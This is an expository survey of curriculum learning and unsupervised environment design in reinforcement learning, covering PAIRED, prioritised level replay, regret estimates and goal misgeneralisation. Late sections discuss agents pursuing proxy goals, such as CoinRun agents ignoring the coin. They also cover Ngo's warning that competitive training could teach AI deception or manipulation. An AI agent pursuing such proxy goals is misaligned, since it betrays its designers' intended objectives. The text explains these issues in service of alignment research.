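A designer can use success rates to concentrate training on tasks that produce mixed groups:

1. Have the current model attempt each task several times, and record how often it succeeds.
2. Set aside the tasks that it always or never solves, or those outside a chosen band, such as 10% to 90%.
3. Train on the remaining tasks for a while.
4. Measure all the tasks again, including those set aside, because success rates change as the model learns.
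5. Check whether the tasks that stay at zero have a solution at all. If they do, add easier versions, supply worked examples or allow more attempts.

The main benefit is a saving in computation, which the designer can spend on tasks that do contribute to the update.

Measuring success rates takes computation too. Cai and colleagues allowed up to 256 attempts at each problem and repeated the measurement with three random seeds, for a total of up to 768 attempts per problem. That is up to 1.5 million attempts for their 1,948 training problems, and they did this before each of three rounds of training. Stopping at the first success would save most of this computation, bringing the average for one of their models down to about 60 attempts per problem.

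Success rates estimated from fewer attempts are less reliable. A policy with a true success rate of 5% on a task will fail eight times in a row about two times in three, so a filter that relies on eight attempts would discard most such tasks. Cai and colleagues give a formula for the highest true success rate compatible with an unbroken run of failures. At the 95% confidence level, this limit is 31% after eight failures and 1.2% after 256.

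The greatest risk is removing a hard task permanently. If the designer skips step 4, the model will not see the task again, even after it has become good enough to learn from it, and the success rate on the remaining tasks will still look good. A filter can also remove the levels that matter most. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate near zero in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so filtering would discard the mazes that could correct this behaviour.

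### Conflicting results from 2026

The main results of five studies published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether curricula work. Two of them, by Cai and colleagues and by Liu and David, report large gains. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ordering deductive reasoning problems by difficulty. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that an easy-to-hard order did worse than an even mix. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues argue that a suitable mix produces an easy-to-hard progression without any schedule.

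| Study | Learner and tasks | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, February | Language model with 1.5 billion parameters; multiplication | All lengths from 3 to 9 digits, or only 3, 6 and 9 | Nine-digit accuracy rose with all lengths and stayed at zero with the gaps |
| Mordig and colleagues, March | Language models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters; arithmetic and logic puzzles | Easy-to-hard and other schedules against an even mix | No consistent difference |
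| Zhu and colleagues, May | Language model with 107 million parameters; puzzles about people and objects | Three blocks, easy to hard, against an even mix | Even mix ahead by 3.7 or 6.1 points, depending on how they defined difficulty |
| Cai and colleagues, June | Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters; mathematics | Selected problems plus a teacher's solutions, against ordinary reinforcement learning | 10.3 points more problems solved within 256 attempts |
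| Liu and David, June | Q-learning agent; an 8 by 8 map with fires | A generated sequence of maps against random sequences | 100% success against 10% at the shortest training length |

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from their different baselines. Easy tasks help a great deal when the baseline is training on hard tasks alone, but much less, or not at all, when the baseline is a mix that already includes easy tasks.

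### How a mix can order itself

Huang and colleagues explain why training on a mix of difficulties can have the same effect as a curriculum. They analyse a small network that can already carry out single steps and must learn to chain them, with a reward only for the right final answer. Ignoring lucky guesses, a model that gets each step right with probability q solves a chain of L steps with probability q^L. At q = 0.9, it solves 59% of 5-step chains, 21% of 15-step chains and 0.9% of 45-step chains. Practice on the shorter chains raises q, and at q = 0.98 the figures are 90%, 74% and 40%. The model then succeeds often enough on long chains to learn from them, without a schedule that puts the short chains first.

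Training on tasks of graded difficulty works well only if the steps in difficulty are small. When the gap is large, the model learns little more from the short chains because it already solves them almost every time, yet it still almost never solves the long ones. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, progress then stalls for a long time before jumping suddenly. With smaller gaps, the stall is much shorter.

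Their multiplication experiments fit this account. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that trained only on five-digit problems still had zero accuracy after 1,000 updates. Training on three-digit or four-digit problems alone brought accuracy on them above 90% within 100 updates. When the model trained on a mix of all lengths from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to rise shortly after accuracy on the previous one. The model made progress on nine-digit problems in this mix, where they made up a seventh of the problems, but not in a mix of only three, six and nine digits, where they made up a third. This is good evidence that it needed the intermediate lengths.

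The theory covers only one kind of difficulty, the length of the chain. Real problems can also be hard because they require a rare skill that none of the easier problems in the mix require. In that case, practice on the easier problems may not help.

### Why order made no difference in deductive reasoning

Mordig and colleagues compared an even mix of difficulties with two easy-to-hard and two hard-to-easy schedules, giving each the same number of training updates. They then tested the models on problems harder than any in training. One set of arithmetic word problems had one to five reasoning steps in training and up to 18 in the test. Before training, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 3% of the longest problems, those with at least 11 steps. It solved 27% after training on the even mix and 28% after an easy-to-hard schedule. The other schedules gave similar results, as did supervised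 training on worked solutions.

These models hardly needed to start with easy problems. Before any training, the same Llama model already solved 95% of the one-step problems and 39% of the five-step ones. At 39%, a group of eight attempts has a 98% chance of including both successes and failures, so from the beginning the model could learn something from even the hardest training problems.

On another type of arithmetic problem, the model initially solved only 4% of the hardest training examples, and the order still made no clear difference. The even mix may have acted as an implicit curriculum there, since it included easier problems that the model could often solve.

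Ordering may still have benefits that the study did not test. Mordig and colleagues did not measure how quickly the models learned, so a curriculum might have reached the same accuracy sooner. They also tested only fixed schedules, which, unlike the rule for legged robots, do not adjust to the learner's progress.

### Order cannot replace coverage

Zhu and colleagues varied difficulty in two ways. Depth is the number of events the model must follow, such as a ball changing hands several times. Complexity is the amount of distracting material around them, such as other people exchanging other objects. They trained a small model from scratch on shallow, simple puzzles, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 220,000 tasks under different schedules. The test covered every combination of ten depths and six levels of complexity.

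The model solved fewer puzzles on a single attempt when it trained on three blocks of tasks, ordered from easy to hard, than when it trained on an even mix of the same tasks. The gap was 3.7 points when the blocks were ordered by complexity and 6.1 when they were ordered by depth. Dividing the training into more blocks made the results worse. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because each new block partly overwrites what the model learned from earlier ones, and to the time the model spends adapting after each change.

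Reversing the order supports this explanation. Each schedule best preserved performance on the puzzles the model had practised last, which were the hard ones in the easy-to-hard schedule and the easy ones in the hard-to-easy schedule. Neither schedule matched the even mix over the whole range of difficulty. Drawing 20% of the tasks in the easy-to-hard schedule from earlier blocks mainly helped with the easier puzzles, which the model had been forgetting.

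Coverage had at least as much effect as order. With the same number of tasks, a model trained on a mix that varied both depth and complexity solved 57.5% of puzzles, compared with 51.0% when training concentrated on complexity and 50.3% when it concentrated on depth. Coverage mattered most for abductive puzzles, where the model has to work out a missing event from what happened before and after it. Average performance on these puzzles fell below its starting level at combinations of depth and complexity that the training had left out.

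It is less clear why Zhu and colleagues found that ordering tasks hurt performance when Mordig and colleagues did not. Larger models with broad pretraining may forget less from one block to the next than a model with 107 million parameters, but neither study tested this. Zhu and colleagues also ran each schedule only once and warn that differences of a few points may not be reliable. Their result is a reason to be careful with strict blocks, but it doesn't show that blocks will do worse in every system.

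Whether a curriculum helps also depends on what the test covers. Zhu and colleagues scored the model on the whole range of puzzles, so a curriculum scored lower if the model forgot the easy ones. If only the hardest tasks matter, a schedule that ends on them could be the better choice.

### Gains that order does not explain

Liu and David scored their agent only on its hardest map, the target. The agent had to guide a rescue vehicle across a grid without entering a burning square. A search program made copies of the target map with fewer fires, and the agent trained on five of these in order of difficulty before moving to the target. For comparison, Liu and David trained agents on 30 random sequences of six maps, then repeated this with the maps in each sequence sorted from easy to hard.

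| Training steps per map | Target map only | Random sequences | Random sequences, sorted | Generated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 47% | 43% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

Sorting the random maps made almost no difference, since 10% and 13% correspond to three and four successful runs out of 30. If order explained the advantage of the generated sequence, sorting should have closed much of the gap, so the choice of maps must account for most of it. Because the generated maps were variants of the target, a route that worked on one was probably a good starting point for the next. The generated sequence also ended on the target map itself, and the paper does not state that the random sequences did.

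Here too, the agent needed intermediate steps. The agent reached the goal every time after training on the three hardest maps in turn, but never after training on only the two hardest.

Cai and colleagues combined a curriculum with imitation learning. In each of three rounds, they sorted the training problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them. They chose 20 to 43 problems at the edge of its ability or just beyond, had a stronger model write solutions, and trained the model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning on problems within a selected range of difficulty. They wanted the model to sometimes solve problems it had never solved, so that its groups of attempts at those problems would contain both successes and failures.

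The results suggest that the combination works. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 9.8. Of the 538 problems that the original models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. About 38 problems that the original models had solved were no longer solved, which left 350 unsolved.

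These gains are not evidence for an easy-to-hard order, because the difficulty ranges did not move steadily in that direction. One model started with only the hardest problems and ended with the full range, while another used the same range in all three rounds. Cai and colleagues also did not test the teacher's solutions separately from the selection of problems, or state that both methods had the same training budget. Two of the three benchmarks contain only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises the score by 3.3 points.

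A designer whose model never solves the hardest tasks can therefore begin by adding intermediate tasks to the mix and checking whether success rates rise. If no such tasks are available, a few worked solutions may help. A strict sequence is worth trying when even the intermediate tasks are out of reach, as they were for the robot that needed ten correct actions, or when an even mix would spend too much time on tasks the learner can't yet solve. Keeping some earlier tasks in later stages then protects against forgetting.

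### Ordering training by risk

A curriculum can also follow something other than difficulty. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested changing the kind of training over time to make a highly capable system safer. He considered four settings, or regimes, in which most of the training might take place:

1. A language model learns to answer questions correctly.
2. An agent learns limited tasks, such as games, by reinforcement learning.
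3. An agent learns general tasks over long periods in a large simulated world.
4. Agents compete with one another.

Ngo thought the regimes ran from safest to most dangerous, and also from the hardest way to develop general intelligence to the easiest. Question answering might never produce a system that pursues goals. Long training in a large simulation could reward large-scale goals, and competition could also teach deception, manipulation or aggression.

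He proposed beginning with competition, the most dangerous regime, and moving to safer ones as the agent became more capable, ending with question answering. This order rests on the hypothesis that the main difficulty with safer regimes is getting started. If so, an already capable agent could keep improving in them almost as quickly, under less pressure to develop large-scale goals.

Ngo gave three reasons to think this might be true. Designers can make language tasks and other limited tasks almost as hard as they like, so the agent would not run out of challenges. An intelligent agent explores better, so sparse rewards would hold it back less. An agent that had already dealt with a world of objects could also connect words to them, which might be difficult to learn from text alone. He thought this last reason relied especially on intuition.

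The plan also requires that the agent lose its dangerous tendencies when it changes regime, and Ngo was very unsure that it would. He suggested finding the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals and removing it before the next stage, which would require a way to locate it. The two requirements conflict because the agent's abilities have to survive the later training while its motives fade. Zhu and colleagues found that later training can weaken earlier skills, but their experiments did not measure goals.

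Question answering may also be less safe than the ranking assumes. Giving good advice on how to maximise a company's profit, for example, may require a model of human psychology and the ability to plan far ahead.

Ngo presented the proposal as brainstorming and had no experiments to support it. He pointed out that developers already trained language models in the opposite order, first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning, as they still usually do. He suggested testing whether early training in a simulated world produces better language models, and whether researchers can separate the pursuit of goals from other abilities in a trained network.

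## Selecting training levels by the learner's regret

A filter based on success rates cannot distinguish an impossible maze from a solvable one that the learner always fails, because the success rate is zero on both. Regret does distinguish them, since it is zero on the impossible maze and large on the solvable one. Several algorithms therefore use regret to choose what a policy trains on next. Their main difficulty is that true regret is usually unknown, so they have to estimate it.

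### A game between a level chooser and a learner

In unsupervised environment design, the designer specifies which features of the environment can vary, and an algorithm selects or builds levels based on how the learner is doing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* proposed the idea, which is easiest to understand as a game between the learner and the level chooser. The learner's payoff is its return on the levels it gets, and the designer defines the level chooser's payoff.

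If that payoff is the same for every level, the chooser is indifferent, and drawing levels uniformly at random is as good as any other strategy. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, treat domain randomisation as this special case. Other payoffs make the chooser respond to the learner. Suppose there are three levels, with these returns:

| Level | Best possible return | Learner's return | Regret |
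|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Goal behind solid walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A chooser rewarded with the negative of the learner's return will pick a walled-off goal and keep picking it, because no amount of training can raise the return there. *Emergent Complexity* reports a similar failure with a simulated hopping robot. Once the chooser could push on the robot's joints as hard as the robot could, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

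A chooser that maximises regret picks the winding maze. If training raises the learner's return there to 0.77, the regret falls to 0.03 and the chooser picks the open room next. With thousands of levels, the same process can produce a curriculum without anyone scheduling it. It can also find rare but important levels. For the mouse that always runs to the corner, the highest-regret mazes are those with the cheese somewhere else, even if a random generator rarely produces them.

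### The minimax-regret policy

The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone. If the chooser's payoff is regret, the learner's policy at equilibrium is a minimax-regret policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

π* ∈ argmin_π max_θ G(π; θ)

Ordinary training maximises average return, which can favour a different policy from minimax regret. *Emergent Complexity* gives an example with six policies and five levels. One reliable policy earns 75 on every level. Five risky policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and each fails on a different level. If the levels are equally likely, each risky policy averages 80 and beats the reliable one. No other fixed training distribution can make the reliable policy the best, because the risky policies average 80 between them on every level, so at least one always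 has an expected return of 80 or more. But the reliable policy's worst regret is only 25, against 100 for each risky policy, so minimax regret selects the reliable one.

The paper proves a more general result. Suppose every outcome counts as a success or a failure, and returns vary less within each class than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then so does the minimax-regret policy. This holds because a policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret smaller than the gap on every level, whereas failing on a solvable level gives regret of at least the gap.

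The paper's own maze reward does not meet these conditions. It falls from nearly 1 for a quick success to 0.1 for a slow one, so returns vary by almost 0.9 among successes, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The result also assumes that policies do not randomise. In the example above, a learner that picked one of the five risky policies at random for each episode would have an expected return of 80 on every level. Its regret would be 20, lower than the reliable policy's 25, yet it would fail in one episode out of five.

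Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues point out that their guarantees, like those of *Emergent Complexity*, apply at equilibrium and do not show that any algorithm reaches it.

### PAIRED: estimating regret with a second learner

*Emergent Complexity* introduced an algorithm called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three networks: the protagonist, which is the policy the designer wants, a second learner called the antagonist, and a generator that builds levels. Each round of training has four steps:

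1. The generator builds a level. In the maze experiments it placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

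Both learners get zero reward on an impossible level, so the generator gets no reward for building one. If faster solutions earn more reward, the generator's reward is highest for the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist learns to solve such levels, the generator has to build harder ones.

The researchers tested the trained policies on hand-designed mazes not used in training. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's policies reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for policies trained against a return-minimising chooser and 0% for those trained with uniform randomisation. In another difficult maze, PAIRED's policies succeeded in 18% of attempts, compared with 0% for both alternatives.

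The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) added a locked door and a key to the mazes. In a few levels the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so it is unlikely to have learned to use the key either. When both fail, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator isn't rewarded for building more of these levels. As a result, PAIRED's policies did very badly on test mazes that required the key.

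Jiang and colleagues found a different problem in a car-racing simulator. The generator produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist's driving. After training on them, the protagonist drove badly even on easy tracks.

### Keeping, replaying and editing levels

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) contrasts methods like PAIRED, which slowly learn to generate levels, with methods that quickly sort through existing ones. The best-known of the latter is prioritised level replay, which keeps a buffer of levels that seem useful:

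1. With a fixed probability, draw a new level from a random generator. Otherwise, draw one from the buffer.
2. Run the policy on the level and update it.
3. Score the level by how much the policy still seems to have to learn there.
4. Keep the level if its score is among the highest so far, and drop the lowest-scoring level if the buffer is full.

The probability of replaying level i depends on its score and on how long ago the policy last trained on it. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, give the usual formula:

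P(i) = (1 − τ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + τ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1, and β controls how strongly the formula favours high-scoring levels. The counter c is the number of draws so far, Cᵢ is its value when level i was last drawn, and τ is the weight given to the time since then. With three levels, β = 1 and τ = 0, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. If τ is 0.3, and the third level was last drawn eight draws ago while the others were drawn one draw ago, the third level's probability rises from 18% to 37%. Revisiting levels that haven't been drawn recently keeps their scores up to date.

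The robust variant by Jiang and colleagues no longer updates the policy on new random levels. It uses them only for scoring and trains the policy on replayed levels. This means training on less data, but random levels pull the policy towards good average performance. Suppose a regret-maximising chooser supplies a share p of the training levels and a random generator supplies the rest. The policy's worst regret at equilibrium is then within 2B(1 − p) of the minimum, where B is the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the levels are random, this bound is 1 and guarantees nothing, but it falls to zero when the updates use no random levels.

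In the racing experiment, the robust variant made half as many updates as the original and still drove better on 20 replicas of Formula One tracks. In the mazes, it outperformed the original when both made the same number of updates. Both versions beat published results for PAIRED while using less than a tenth of the training steps.

ACCEL (Parker-Holder et al., 2022) adds an editing step. It takes a high-scoring level from the buffer, makes a few random changes, such as adding or removing walls, and runs the policy on the result. If the edited level also scores high, it joins the buffer and can be edited again. Many small edits can turn a nearly empty room into a complicated maze that a random generator might never produce in one go. Each version along the way is at the edge of what the policy can do.

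### Two estimates and how they mislead

Prioritised level replay and ACCEL need a substitute for each level's true regret. The two usual scores both use V(s), the learner's prediction of its future return from state s, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms train alongside the policy.

The first substitute is positive value loss, which measures how far results exceed the learner's predictions:

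PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k , 0 ), where δ_k = r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

T is the length of the episode, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on later prediction errors. A negative inner sum counts as zero. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum equals the return earned from step t onwards minus V(s_t).

The other substitute compares the predictions with R_max, the highest return the learner has ever had on that level. Its usual name is maximum Monte Carlo:

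MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

Three made-up levels, each with a single decision and no discounting, show how these scores can go wrong:

| Level | Best possible | Learner's average | Prediction | Best so far | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable but never solved | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered but underestimated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
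| Decided by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Neither score identifies the only level where the learner can still improve. The scores reflect an error in the learner's predictions on the mastered level, and on the last level they count good luck as room for improvement.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether such errors matter in practice. They used a simulated robot that finds its way past obstacles with a laser range sensor, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with learnability, the score p(1 − p). Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that many solved levels scored as highly as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the learner's predictions are poor because its sensor covers so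 little of the map.

Averaged over training, the learner already succeeded on 84% to 97% of its attempts at levels in the buffers, depending on the algorithm and the score. Those levels had a mean learnability of 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. Randomly sampled levels in the same study had a mean of 0.01, so by this measure selecting levels by score was barely better than sampling them at random.

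Rutherford and colleagues instead measure success rates directly. Their method, sampling for learnability, periodically runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest learnability. The levels it selected had a mean learnability of 0.22. When each policy was tested on its own worst levels, the policies trained this way did better than those trained with prioritised replay in all four test environments, and better than those trained with ACCEL in the three where ACCEL could run.

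A further test suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not the idea of using it. When the researchers allowed only solvable levels and scored them by the failure rate 1 − p, which is close to true regret in this task, the policies did as well as those from their own method. The same score worked badly when impossible levels were included, because their 100% failure rate looks like high regret.

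### A new estimate and a different kind of generator

Mead and colleagues propose a score called maximised negative advantage, which measures how far the learner falls short of its own predictions instead of how far it exceeds them. Suppose the learner predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of an episode. The prediction rises to 0.7 when the goal comes into view, then falls to 0.2 after a wrong turn and to 0 when time runs out. Positive value loss is zero here, because the result was never better than predicted. But if the prediction of 0.7 was right, some policy could have earned at least 0.7 by reaching the same state and continuing well, so the learner, which earned 0, fell short by at least 0.7.

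To calculate the score at step t, take the rewards over the next j steps plus the discounted prediction after them, for every j from 0 to n:

U_j = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(j−1) r_{t+j−1} + γ^j V(s_{t+j})

The shortfall is the largest of these values minus the last one, max_j U_j − U_n. The score averages the shortfall over different values of n and over all steps of the episode. It is a lower bound on regret only if the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate. Predictions that are too high could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the learner has never solved. The first level in the table above, which is solvable but which the learner has never solved, therefore still scores zero.

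Their other proposal, dynamic environment generation (DEGen), changes how a generator builds levels. PAIRED's generator finishes the maze before the learner moves, then gets a single number as its reward. That number doesn't identify which of the generator's 50 or so decisions made the maze hard, and the learner may never have seen some of the walls. In DEGen, the generator fills in squares only as they come into the learner's view. For each group of squares, it receives the part of the score that the learner produces just after seeing them, so it gets feedback much more often.

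The table shows the percentage of hand-designed test levels that the trained policies solved, averaged over eight training runs. The key mazes all require the agent to unlock a door, and Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle.

| Method | Score | Plain mazes | Key mazes | Key mazes, trained on 17 × 17 | Key mazes, trained on 21 × 21 | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | None | 76 | 52 | – | – | 0 |
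| Sampling for learnability | p(1 − p) | 88 | 68 | – | – | 2 |
| Prioritised replay | PVL | 75 | 3 | – | – | 13 |
| Prioritised replay | MaxMC | 83 | 29 | – | – | 36 |
| Prioritised replay | New score | 92 | 84 | 77 | 43 | 36 |
| ACCEL | PVL | 87 | 45 | – | – | 16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86 | 72 | – | – | 51 |
| ACCEL | New score | 91 | 90 | 57 | 31 | 21 |
| DEGen | New score | 96 | 93 | 78 | 80 | 49 |

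In the key mazes, prioritised replay with either of the old scores did much worse than uniform randomisation. Selecting levels by a bad estimate of regret can therefore be worse than not selecting them. Replacing the score, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged, raised the result to 84%, from 3% with one old score and 29% with the other. This is strong evidence that the score was the problem.

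In Sokoban, however, ACCEL did far better with MaxMC than with the new score. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and most of the others are hard, so a score that favours easier levels may help there. A designer should therefore test more than one score, with uniform randomisation as the baseline.

The evidence for DEGen is mixed. Its advantage is clear when training mazes measure 21 by 21 squares, but at 17 by 17 it only matches prioritised replay. The comparison also gave each method the same number of policy updates, which took DEGen about 26 hours in the key mazes and prioritised replay about 7, so prioritised replay might have caught up with the extra time.

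### When the worst regret cannot be reduced

The chooser can select the wrong levels even when it measures regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent earns 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away from it, but it can't see which side the goal is on. Its best strategy is to guess, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in both versions of the maze. Suppose the chooser can also pick ordinary mazes, where regret is never above 0.9. It will always pick the T-shaped mazes, even though the agent has nothing more to learn from them, so the agent will never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

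This outcome satisfies the definition of minimax regret. The largest regret cannot go below 1, so any policy whose regret never exceeds 1 qualifies, however badly it does elsewhere. Learnability has the same weakness here, because an agent that guesses between two options succeeds half the time, which earns the level the highest possible learnability score.

The repair is to play the game in rounds:

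1. Train with a regret-maximising chooser until the worst regret stops falling.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that could occur on the levels chosen so far.
3. Start a new round with the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that is not frozen.
4. Repeat until no levels remain, or for a fixed number of rounds.

Beukman and colleagues prove that this keeps the original limit on regret, and that the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next.

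A test of an approximate version, called ReMiDi, used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the rest the correct lever is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing on a hidden level gives an average return of about −9.7 and a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is at most 2. Robust prioritised replay, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed on the visible ones. ReMiDi did equally well on the hidden levels and solved all the visible ones.

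The researchers designed these tests to produce the problem, which they acknowledge has seldom been serious in standard benchmarks. They expect it to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires working out which sequences could occur on earlier levels, which is easy for a lever game but not for a realistic simulator.

### False odds about hidden facts

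Selecting levels can also teach a policy the wrong probabilities. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors and can't see which one its charger is behind. In deployment, the charger is behind the left door 90% of the time. A robot that always goes left has an average return of 0.9, the best possible without more information.

A regret-maximising chooser now places the charger. A robot that always goes left has zero regret when the charger is on the left and a regret of 1 when it is on the right, so the chooser puts it on the right. If the robot switches to the right, the chooser moves the charger to the left. At equilibrium, the charger is equally likely to be on either side and the robot goes each way half the time, so it succeeds only 50% of the time in deployment.

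The robot's success rate is 40 percentage points lower because it learned odds that hold only in training. The half-and-half policy guarantees a 50% success rate whatever the odds, so it would be sensible if the designer had no idea where the charger usually is, but it is a poor choice when the true odds are known.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* identified this problem in 2022 and proposed SAMPLR. As Beukman and colleagues describe it, the policy trains on fictitious transitions in which the hidden facts follow their true distribution. In the example, the chooser could still pick difficult floor plans, but when the robot reached a door, the program would redraw the charger's position with odds of 90 to 10 and calculate the reward from the new position. If the robot had already seen a clue, the program would have to use the odds given that clue.

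The method requires the designer to know the true odds and to have a simulator that can change a hidden fact partway through an episode. It also assumes that the chooser keeps picking every kind of level that occurs in reality. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-maximising chooser may not, as the T-shaped mazes show.

### Drift away from the levels that matter

Selecting levels by regret alone ignores how likely each level is in deployment. Suppose a generator can produce both warehouse floors and labyrinths, but the policy will be deployed only in warehouses. If the policy's regret is 0.1 in warehouses and 0.5 in labyrinths, this method will fill training with labyrinths. Some of the skill may carry over to warehouses, but the minimax guarantee is weak here. If no policy can get its worst regret in the labyrinths below 0.4, the guarantee allows a regret of 0.4 in the warehouses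 too.

Garcin and colleagues made this criticism in *DRED* (2024). They proposed collecting a small sample of levels from the distribution that matters and fitting a generative model to it to guide level generation. New levels then vary while keeping the structure of real ones. Rutherford and colleagues caution that such data may be unavailable or may bias the training. For instance, if the sample contains only tidy warehouses, the generated levels will probably also be tidy.

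A simpler safeguard is to reserve part of the training for the real task. Mitsides and colleagues do this in a system that uses a language model to write code for new levels of Craftax, a survival game with many stages. A fifth of the simulation in every update comes from the unmodified game, and the language model receives the agent's results there before it writes the next levels. The system scores levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. Its agents had a 17% higher average return than the strongest alternative and sometimes won late fights that the other methods' agents never won.

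All these methods can choose only among the levels that the designer's parameters allow. Jiang and colleagues warn that the methods cannot be expected to produce a robust policy if those parameters do not cover the intended use, as when a maze generator can put the cheese only in the corner.

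## Training on the rare situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy

If a mouse always runs to the corner, a method that selects levels by regret should find mazes where the cheese is elsewhere and train on them, even if the designer never suspected the mouse was ignoring the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a version of this for ideal training, but in their experiments current algorithms did this only partly.

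### What counts as a distinguishing level

Running to the corner is a proxy goal, and a mouse that still runs there skilfully when the cheese is elsewhere is an example of goal misgeneralisation. A distinguishing level is one where a policy that pursues the proxy goal scores badly on the intended goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make "badly" precise with a number C. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Suppose the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner. A mouse that takes this route gets the cheese by accident, but a mouse that takes the other route misses it, so the level still counts as C-distinguishing. If walls enclose the cheese, no policy can reach it, so the level is not C-distinguishing.

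### Two early cases

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which they placed the coin at random. Agents trained with random placement in just 2% of levels pursued the coin far more reliably than those trained with none, and larger shares helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described 2% as enough to prevent the failure, a slightly stronger claim than the original one of great improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin to explain goal misgeneralisation.

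The success rate alone can hide the failure, because an agent running to the end of the level often bumps into the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with the coin at the end still got it in 59% of 50,000 levels where the coin was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and used that rate as a baseline.

Shah and colleagues describe a case in which the situation that separates the goal from the proxy comes later in the same episode. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The team trained the agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless,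 but it kept collecting them and ate fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Letting training episodes run long enough for the monsters to disappear could therefore fix the problem without changing the reward or the map.

### Why good average performance is not enough

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. Since training rarely finds the exact optimum, suppose also that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

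**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_{π′} V(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V(π; Λ_deploy) < max_{π′} V(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

If levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy are rare enough, a policy can pursue the proxy goal everywhere, pass training, and lose more than βC in deployment.

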